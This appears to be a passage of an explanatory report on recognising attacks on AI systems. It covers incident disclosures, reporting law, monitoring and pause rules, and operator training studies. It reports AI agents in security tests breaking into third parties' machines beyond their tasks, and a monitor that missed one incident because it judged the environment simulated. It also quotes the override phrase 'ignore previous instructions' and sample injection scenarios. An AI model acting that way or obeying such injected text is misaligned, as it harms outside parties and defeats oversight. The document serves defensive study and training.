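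Anthropic's search for further incidents failed for a different reason. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. It had relied on AI agents to assemble and search the transcripts, and they missed a set from other tests with internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The office of US Rep. Casar had asked Anthropic in a letter whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

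The January test began with ordinary faults. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model then tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's machine. An engineer who read only the beginning of the transcript would have found two real bugs and might have stopped reading.

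Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much more convincing because it did not begin with a list of tests that staff believed had internet access. It still depended on the first scan recognising the signs and on Claude judging the flagged transcripts correctly.

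### When the law asks about the cause

Some laws require a company to consider whether an incident is an attack before its engineers have finished looking for a bug. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity rules for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 23, an organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Where applicable, the warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects "unlawful or malicious acts", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The organisation must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident.

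The duty to report can apply even if no one has recognised an attack. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, and an accidental outage can meet that test. The word "suspected" also sets a low bar, since a company can suspect an attack without proof. According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning needs only enough information to make the authorities aware of the incident and let the organisation ask for help.

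The diagnosis still influences whether a company reports the incident. If a support assistant gives a few customers a wrong link, an engineer who assumes a model error will see a minor fault. But if an intruder used a stolen password to put the link there, they might be able to alter every document, and the incident could be significant because of the harm it could cause. A company that has ruled out an attack may therefore not file a report, and so never reach the question about malicious acts.

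The deadlines can also pass before the diagnosis changes. Suppose the company in the 39-day example had considered the first failure significant on day 1. It would have sent the early warning by day 2 and the notification by day 4. The final report would have been due within a month of the notification, or by about day 34. The company could therefore have reported a faulty update to the authorities five days before anyone suspected an attack.

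Rules for failures that come from an AI model's own behaviour are less settled. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code for general-purpose AI called for analysing an incident's root cause, but that the EU had not yet described how to do so.

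### Procedures that keep an attack in view

The simplest remedy is for an engineer to copy the logs, the model and prompt versions, the retrieved documents and, if possible, the contents of memory before restarting or rolling back the system. If this takes five minutes, it adds about 83 hours of delay over 1,000 failures. Given the costs and the 1% base rate assumed earlier, copying is still worthwhile after every failure. A script can automate the copying, but a team should skip a slow copy if people are in danger.

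Preserving evidence shortens the delay only if somebody reads it. OpenAI preserved the storage of its package service on 5 July but took until 20 July to connect its agents to the break-in. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues more generally that collecting information about incidents does not in itself reduce risk, and that methods for analysing it are still at an early stage.

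A team can also keep both explanations open by having the engineer record on the ticket the most likely cause, a plausible hostile cause, and one check that would tell them apart. In the 39-day example, the engineer might have written on the first ticket, "faulty update, or someone edited the documents; check the edit history before closing". That check could have exposed the stolen account by day 3. If the check isn't possible yet, the engineer can close the repair but mark the cause as unknown. At 15 minutes per ticket, 1,000 failures a year would take 250 hours. The greater danger is that engineers will copy the same hostile cause into every ticket and stop thinking about it.

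Reviewing repeated failures together can reveal connections that are easy to miss when each failure has its own ticket. An AI model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts, and the company says the correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion into its systems. A company could do the same with bug reports by reviewing them together whenever three in a month have something in common.

The number of false alarms depends on what counts as "something in common". Suppose a company receives 20 unrelated tickets a month, each equally likely to involve any of ten components. Each component has about a 32% chance of receiving three or more tickets, so the rule would trigger about three unnecessary reviews a month. If the rule is instead based on matches in 100 more specific features, such as a particular document or supplier, and each ticket has one of them, chance alone would trigger a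 review only about once every ten months. This narrower rule only works if the tickets record such details.

The most demanding remedy is to require responders to justify keeping a system running after an alert, whereas now they often have to justify stopping it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop. In August, the company announced that it would reverse the burden of proof for its most severe alerts, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The rule applies to research work such as training runs and tests, and concerns dangerous behaviour by the company's own models, but the same procedure could work for outside attacks.

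Automated monitors watch the model's internal activity, reasoning, and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something concerning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security, and research teams. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to prove the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

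The argument for the rule is that a pause usually costs much less than an attack. Suppose a six-hour pause costs $30,000 and letting a real intrusion continue costs $3 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds 1%. A team that waits until an attack is the more likely explanation is using a threshold of 50%.

False alarms could still make the rule unworkable. If there are 20 severe alerts a month and responders can clear 15 in time, the remaining five cause 30 hours of pauses, about 4% of the month. With 200 alerts and the same success rate, the pauses would total 300 hours, more than 40% of the month. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate in its announcement, but it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Missing an incident is also expensive. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*,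 Forlini (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at $4 million to $15 million.

A deadline also gives responders a reason to accept a convenient explanation. The scanning on 27 June did come from a test, so someone with 30 minutes to decide might have called the alert a false positive. The rule would have stopped the test only if responders had to show that the activity was harmless, not just identify its source. Frequent pauses would add to the pressure, much as repeated false warnings led the pilots in the flight simulator to turn down their collision alerts.

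The rule also depends on monitors not accepting innocent explanations too easily. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors on three of its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor had classified the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning, so the 30 minutes would never have started.

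Fully pausing a system that serves customers may do more harm than the failure. An attacker who learned about the rule could also set off alerts to shut the service down. A company can limit both problems by pausing only the dangerous functions. The online shop, for example, could let its agent keep answering questions but require employees to approve each refund until someone has explained the alert.

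## Can operators be trained to recognise attacks?

Engineers need to know which attacks could plausibly explain a problem before they can list one on a ticket, and what to check before they can rule it out. Training might teach both. In experiments, clinicians and pilots felt better prepared after training, and air traffic controllers also got better at identifying simulated attacks. But none of these people operated AI systems, and nobody tested months later whether they could tell an attack from a fault.

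### The main forms of training

The forms of training differ most in whether participants already know they are dealing with an attack.

| Form | What participants do | Do they know there is an attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing | Read or watch an explanation of the types of attack | Yes, and they have no failure to diagnose |
| Simulator | Run a realistic copy of a system while instructors interfere with it | Not if the instructors keep quiet about it |
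| Discussion exercise, or tabletop | Talk through their response to an invented incident | Usually |
| Capture-the-flag contest | Solve security puzzles, often by breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) | Yes |
| Live red-team exercise | Do their normal work while authorised attackers (the red team) target a deployed model | Often not |

In an AI capture-the-flag contest, a player might have to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. This is probably a better way to learn how prompt injection works than reading about it, but the player never has to wonder whether the chatbot just has a bug.

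A live red-team exercise can test whether operators recognise attacks, because the red team knows the true cause of each failure and can compare it with the operators' diagnosis. A company that already pays for such exercises could record these diagnoses at little extra cost. The main danger is that staff who know a red team is active may dismiss a real intrusion as part of the exercise, much as OpenAI's responders let suspicious scanning continue because it came from a test.

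The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run discussion exercises about AI. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, held with companies, federal agencies and international partners. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations adopting AI. The finished playbook, announced in January 2025 (CISA, 2025), sets out voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security incidents and explains what the agency does with the information it receives.

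The exercises aimed to improve information sharing and response plans, and to examine how companies handle an AI incident with several stages. Those skills matter once somebody has recognised a security incident, but the stated objectives did not include testing whether participants could recognise one. A facilitator could add such a test by starting with an unexplained fall in a model's accuracy, handing out the logs a few at a time, and asking participants at each stage what the likely cause was.

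A newer programme, HAT-Lab, lets people experience attacks on AI agents directly. Li and colleagues built it for their experiment on compromised agents and propose it as a "security flight simulator". Over 90% of the users who perceived the risks said the experience had made them more cautious. HAT-Lab is for people who use agents, but operators could learn from the same scenarios. Li and colleagues also found that people with a "security mindset", meaning a healthy scepticism and a habit of judging for themselves, noticed attacks at a rate 39.5% higher than others. Because these people had that mindset before the experiment, the difference doesn't show that training can create it.

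### Feeling prepared and detecting attacks

Most studies of this kind of training measure how people feel afterwards. In *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies*, Straw, Dobbin and colleagues (2024) ran half-day sessions for 14 clinicians, including three medical students, at hospitals in the UK. After a lecture on illnesses caused by technology, participants took turns treating an actor playing a patient while the others watched by video link. The group then discussed the case.

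None of the four cases involved AI, and only one involved malice. In that case, a pregnant woman had come to the emergency department after a fall at home, and her abusive partner had put spyware on her phone. In the other cases, a police taser had disrupted a patient's brain stimulator, an implanted defibrillator was pressing on nerves, and a teenager wanted to know whether a microchip in his hand would affect his basketball.

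The clinicians rated their awareness and knowledge of such cases and their ability to investigate, treat and find resources for them. All five ratings rose significantly. However, the study had no comparison group, and Straw and colleagues didn't test whether the clinicians could later recognise a new case. The ratings may have risen because people usually feel they know more about a subject after spending half a day on it.

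The discussions are more informative than the ratings. One participant said that "you just always presume the device is working well", and others would have considered the device only after ruling out every bodily cause. In the spyware case, several participants said they would have questioned the patient's mental health before suspecting surveillance. They also asked for a helpline for faulty devices, like the service that British doctors use for advice on poisons. A company could provide a similar helpline for its support agents, who would then only need to know when to call.

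An experiment with airline pilots shows that being aware of cyber threats can be far from enough to detect an attack. The French ecology ministry's *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (2023) describes how French and Israeli authorities and the airline ASL tested eight crews of two in a Boeing 737 simulator. The crews thought it was a routine session. All of them received a self-study package about the rudder, and some also received one about cyber threats to modern aircraft, just before they boarded.

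During a flight from Lyon to Bergamo, the instructors simulated five attacks. They also included a fictitious rudder fault to support the cover story. One member of a briefed crew mentioned cybersecurity once. Otherwise, no crew realised during the flight that it was under attack, and none suggested an attack as a possible cause in the debriefings. The briefing made no clear difference to how the crews coped, although with eight crews the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

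Twelve of the 16 pilots answered a survey after the experiment. Two-thirds said they were now more aware of how cyberattacks affect flight safety, and over 90% said they were more aware of the need to report possible attacks. The organisers conclude that the simulator session raised awareness and the self-study package did not. This is plausible, but the pilots answered after learning what the experiment was about, and nobody tested in the simulator whether they would recognise another attack.

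Experience of a real attack doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise another one either. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated attack that took down a hospital's patient records, imaging and telephones. The one physician who took part had worked through a real ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The physician still did not immediately identify a possible attack, even though the simulation took place at a conference on healthcare cybersecurity. One person is very little evidence, but an operator who has seen one real attack could easily miss the signs of another at first.

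The best evidence that training improves detection comes from *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight Swedish air traffic controllers. The controllers directed simulated traffic in which an attacker could, for example, clone an aircraft on the screen or make an aircraft report a false altitude. After a practice run and a short briefing, they completed a scored run of 25 minutes. They then watched a training video about what the attacks would look like and completed another scored run.

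Controllers earned 100 points for identifying an attack within a minute and fewer for slower answers, down to 50. They lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for not answering within eight minutes. Hagl and colleagues then adjusted the scores for how hard each type of attack was to identify. Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the average rose from −391 to −199. The improvement was statistically significant, but every controller still scored below zero.

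Hagl and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the controllers learned from the video or just from practice. The controllers also knew that attacks were coming, and the simulator targeted aircraft with a probability of 30% or 40%. Hagl and colleagues describe no innocent faults that could have caused the same symptoms, so the controllers practised recognising which attack they were seeing, which is easier than noticing an attack among ordinary malfunctions. One controller said it was hard to stay alert to such situations at work because they almost never occur.

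### Does a warning help during an attack?

A company might try to make up for limited training by warning operators when it suspects an attack. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) tested this with 22 pilots in a flight simulator. They told the pilots the study was about cockpit design. Each pilot flew the same approach to Munich five times, and two of the flights counted for the experiment.

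For half the pilots, an attacker had tampered with a radio beacon on the ground. The needle that points to the beacon swung round eight nautical miles too early, as if the aircraft had already passed it. The correct response was to keep flying and turn 3.8 miles before the beacon. The other pilots had a normal beacon. Each pilot flew twice, and air traffic control warned them on only one flight that the aircraft might be under a cyberattack. The warning was correct for half the pilots and a false alarm for the rest.

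The table shows how many pilots turned at the right place, after Gontar and colleagues excluded one pilot who did not meet the requirements.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Three more pilots turned correctly when the warning was true and three fewer when it was false, so the total was unchanged at 15 of 21. Neither change was statistically significant. Groups of about ten pilots are too small to show that warnings are useless, but the harm from false alarms may have cancelled out the benefit of true warnings.

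The warning had clearer effects on workload, which the pilots rated from 0 to 100. A true warning reduced it from 49 to 42, a difference that was only just significant on a one-sided test, while a false one increased it from 24 to 37. During a false alarm, pilots also spent 39% of their time looking at the basic flying instruments, down from 60%, probably because they were checking everything else for signs of an attack. An engineer who receives a false warning may similarly neglect the bug that is causing the trouble.

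Pilots who faced the attack had flown about 6,000 hours on average, and the others about 950, which makes the two groups hard to compare. This difference matters less for measuring the effect of the warning, because each pilot flew both with and without one.

The warning was deliberately vague, and air traffic control refused to answer questions about it. Pilots said afterwards that they would have liked to know which systems the attack affected and its possible consequences. Gontar and colleagues recommend that warnings include how certain the threat is and what to do about it. For an AI system, a warning that an outside account edited one of the agent's documents yesterday would probably be more useful than a warning of a possible attack, because the engineer would know where to look.

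### What phishing training achieves

The largest experiments on security training concern phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The employer randomly assigned them to a comparison group or to one of four kinds of training, then sent each of them one simulated phishing email a month over eight months in 2023. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link in an email saw a training page, while those in the comparison group saw only an error message.

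On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the comparison group. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently someone had completed the mandatory annual security training and how likely they were to click.

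The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the training. People completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half lasted less than ten seconds. After completing an interactive session, people had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had received one but not completed it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but completing static pages brought no such benefit, which suggests that carefulness is not the whole explanation.

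Ho and colleagues cite an earlier 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which people who received training clicked more often than those who received none.

These results transfer only partly to operators of AI systems, who have more time and better evidence than someone reading an email and who diagnose failures as part of their job. Engineers would probably also be more attentive to a training exercise that resembled their work than hospital staff were to a web page that interrupted theirs. But experience alone would teach engineers little, because one who closes an attack as a bug may never learn of the mistake, whereas an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email finds out immediately.

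Forgetting is probably a problem for both. Ho and colleagues review studies in which people's scores on security quizzes improved after training but fell back to their earlier level within four or five months. In one study, the benefit disappeared after a month. An operator might go years between attacks, so training whose effect lasts a month would rarely help.

The study's methods apply to AI operators better than its results do. The emails varied so much in difficulty that a company that sent an easy one after a training course would have seen fewer clicks even if the course had taught nothing. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of training from the effect of difficulty because they had a comparison group. Without one, a company that trained its operators and then gave them easier cases would wrongly credit the training with any improvement the easier cases caused.

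Counting clicks on phishing emails also doesn't measure how well people recognise genuine ones. An employee who never clicked on any link would have a perfect record but could not do their job. To find out whether training improves judgement, an experimenter must also count how often people reject genuine emails.

### The limits of teaching attacks

Briefings often teach people to recognise known attack signatures. Suppose a company tells its engineers that prompt injections tend to be in white text and contain phrases like "ignore previous instructions". An attacker could instead write, in ordinary black text, that guests should use a new booking number. An engineer who searched for the known signatures would find nothing, and might be more confident than before the briefing that the problem was a bug.

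Gontar and colleagues argue that attacks vary so much that recognising them by pattern is almost impossible, and that different kinds of tampering can produce the same symptoms. Experience could even mislead a pilot, because a cue that was reliable in one case might be false in the next.

Teaching operators the signatures of known attacks on AI systems is useful, because attackers reuse methods that work and an engineer who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to look for it. Training also needs to cover checks that don't depend on recognising a particular attack, such as replaying a request without one of its sources or comparing an installed file with the reviewed code. Engineers can use these checks for attacks nobody has seen before, and also to find bugs.

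The French and Israeli experiment supports this emphasis on procedures. All the crews responded correctly to the false position signals and the false ground warning, because the aircraft gave an alarm and the pilots had a procedure for it. They didn't need to know that an attacker was responsible. They did worst when the fuel gauges showed more and more fuel, since no alarm sounded and no checklist covered it. Flight safety was never at risk during the experiment, so operators with good procedures arguably don't need to recognise attacks. This argument is weaker for AI systems, because an attacker can keep returning to them, whereas a flight ends within hours.

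Operators could practise such checks with ShadowBox, an inexpensive training method that Gontar and colleagues recommend for pilots. Trainees read or watch an unusual case that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank the possible next steps, explain their choice and compare it with the experts' choice. Callum McMahon's published transcript of the LiteLLM investigation would suit this method well. The trainer could stop after each of Claude's innocent explanations and ask trainees what to check next.

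Training that shows mostly attacks can instead make people too suspicious. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people to detect phishing using sets of emails that were 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, then tested everyone on new emails, 20% of which were phishing. People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the test, but also rejected more genuine emails.

To find out whether such people have better judgement or are just more suspicious, an experimenter can calculate their sensitivity from the test results:

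d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of attacks that an operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the operator reports as attacks. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table uses invented results for an operator who handles 1,000 failures, ten of them attacks.

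| | Attacks reported | Innocent failures reported | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 1.4 |
| After training that only increases suspicion | 7 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 1.4 |
| After training that improves judgement | 7 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 2.2 |

The first course helps operators catch three more attacks but adds 148 false alarms. A company that counted only the attacks caught would rate the two courses equally. The extra false alarms might still be worthwhile if missing an attack is very expensive, but the company could get the same result without paying for a course by telling its engineers to report more of their doubtful cases.

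The organisers of the French and Israeli experiment also warn that, because attacks on aircraft are so unlikely, training could lead crews to blame ambiguous problems on attacks that never happened.

Detailed feedback may help operators learn to recognise attacks. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) report that it helped people more than just learning whether they were right. They also found that the share of phishing emails in training affected how readily people called an email phishing. A course for operators could therefore explain which evidence pointed to the true cause of each failure, whether that was a bug or an attack.

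### An exercise that would test the skill

The exercise below would test whether operators can tell attacks from other failures and whether a course makes them better at it. Its design is inferred from the evidence above, and nobody has shown that it works.

The exercise needs sets of cases in which a bug, an ordinary model error and an attack produce the same symptom. For example:

| Symptom | Bug | Ordinary model error | Attack |
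| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent emails a contract to the wrong person | The address book has failed to update | The model confuses two people with the same surname | A shared document tells the agent to copy in an outside address |
| Summaries of customer feedback omit complaints | The software cuts off long files | The model gives too much weight to the opening comments | One comment contains an instruction to leave out criticism |
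| A fraud detector approves bad payments from one shop | A missing field is filled with zero | The shop sells something new that the model has never seen | Someone has mislabelled that shop's past payments in the training data |

Before using the cases, the organisers should show only the symptoms to a separate group of engineers and ask them to guess the causes. If these engineers do better than chance, the symptoms give the answer away. The participants should have the logs, version histories and replay tools they use at work. One of the Swedish air traffic controllers complained that the simulator lacked the equipment that normally helps distinguish a pilot's error from an attack.

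The organisers would then add the cases to the engineers' normal ticket queue over about three months, with each case pointing to an isolated copy of the system. Suppose 40 engineers each receive 50 of these tickets, including two attacks. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, take the course beforehand, while the other half spend the same time on ordinary debugging practice. Each group would face 40 attacks in total. If the engineers diagnosed about half of these attacks correctly, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the exercise could detect only a large benefit from the course.

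At a more realistic attack rate of 1%, each group would see just ten attacks, and the margin of error would double to about 44 points. The organisers can partly avoid this problem by adding a second test after the three months, in which every engineer diagnoses 30 cases, ten of each kind. This test gives far more data on whether engineers can tell the causes apart, but it can't show whether they would think of an attack during a normal week, because the mix of cases makes attacks seem likely. The queue has to come first because it measures whether they think of attacks unprompted.

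The organisers should report four results separately, because a single score can hide a bad result behind a good one.

| Measure | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| Hits | The share of attacks that engineers refer to the security team |
| False alarms | The share of bugs and model errors that they refer |
| Time to escalation | The share of attacks referred within an hour, a day and a week of the first symptom |
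| Evidence preserved | The share of all cases in which they save the inputs, logs and versions before making a repair |

Singh et al. (2024) used signal detection measures to assess phishing training. Here too, combining hits (attacks recognised as attacks) with false alarms (bugs reported as attacks) gives d′, a measure of how well operators tell the two apart. Average time to escalation would be misleading because it leaves out attacks that nobody escalates. A team that caught only the two easiest attacks within minutes would look faster than one that caught every attack within a day. Saving evidence should count towards the score in every case, because an engineer who mistakes an attack for a bug but saves the logs still allows someone else to correct the diagnosis.

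About six months later, both groups should take the tests again with new cases, to measure how much they have forgotten. Some of the attacks should be of a type the course did not cover. If the trained engineers do better only on the types they studied, the course has taught them only the signatures of those types. The order of the case sets should vary between engineers, so that an easier set isn't mistaken for an improvement. The organisers should explain the cases only after the retest, and then offer the course to the comparison group.

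Running the exercise inside a working company creates some risks. UC San Diego Health told its staff that simulated phishing would take place but not when, and assured them that the results would not affect their employment. A company could do the same here, because without that assurance engineers might refer every ticket to protect themselves. It would also need a coordinator in the security team who knew which tickets were simulated, so that nobody shut down a real service over an invented attack. Engineers should treat every ticket as real unless the coordinator says otherwise, so that they don't dismiss a genuine attack as part of the exercise.

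The time required would put off many companies. At half an hour per ticket, the 2,000 tickets would take engineers 1,000 hours, not counting the second test and the retest. Several companies could share the cases and pool their results, which would also reduce the margin of error. A small company could start with the 30-case test alone and would at least learn whether its engineers can recognise an attack when they have reason to look for one.
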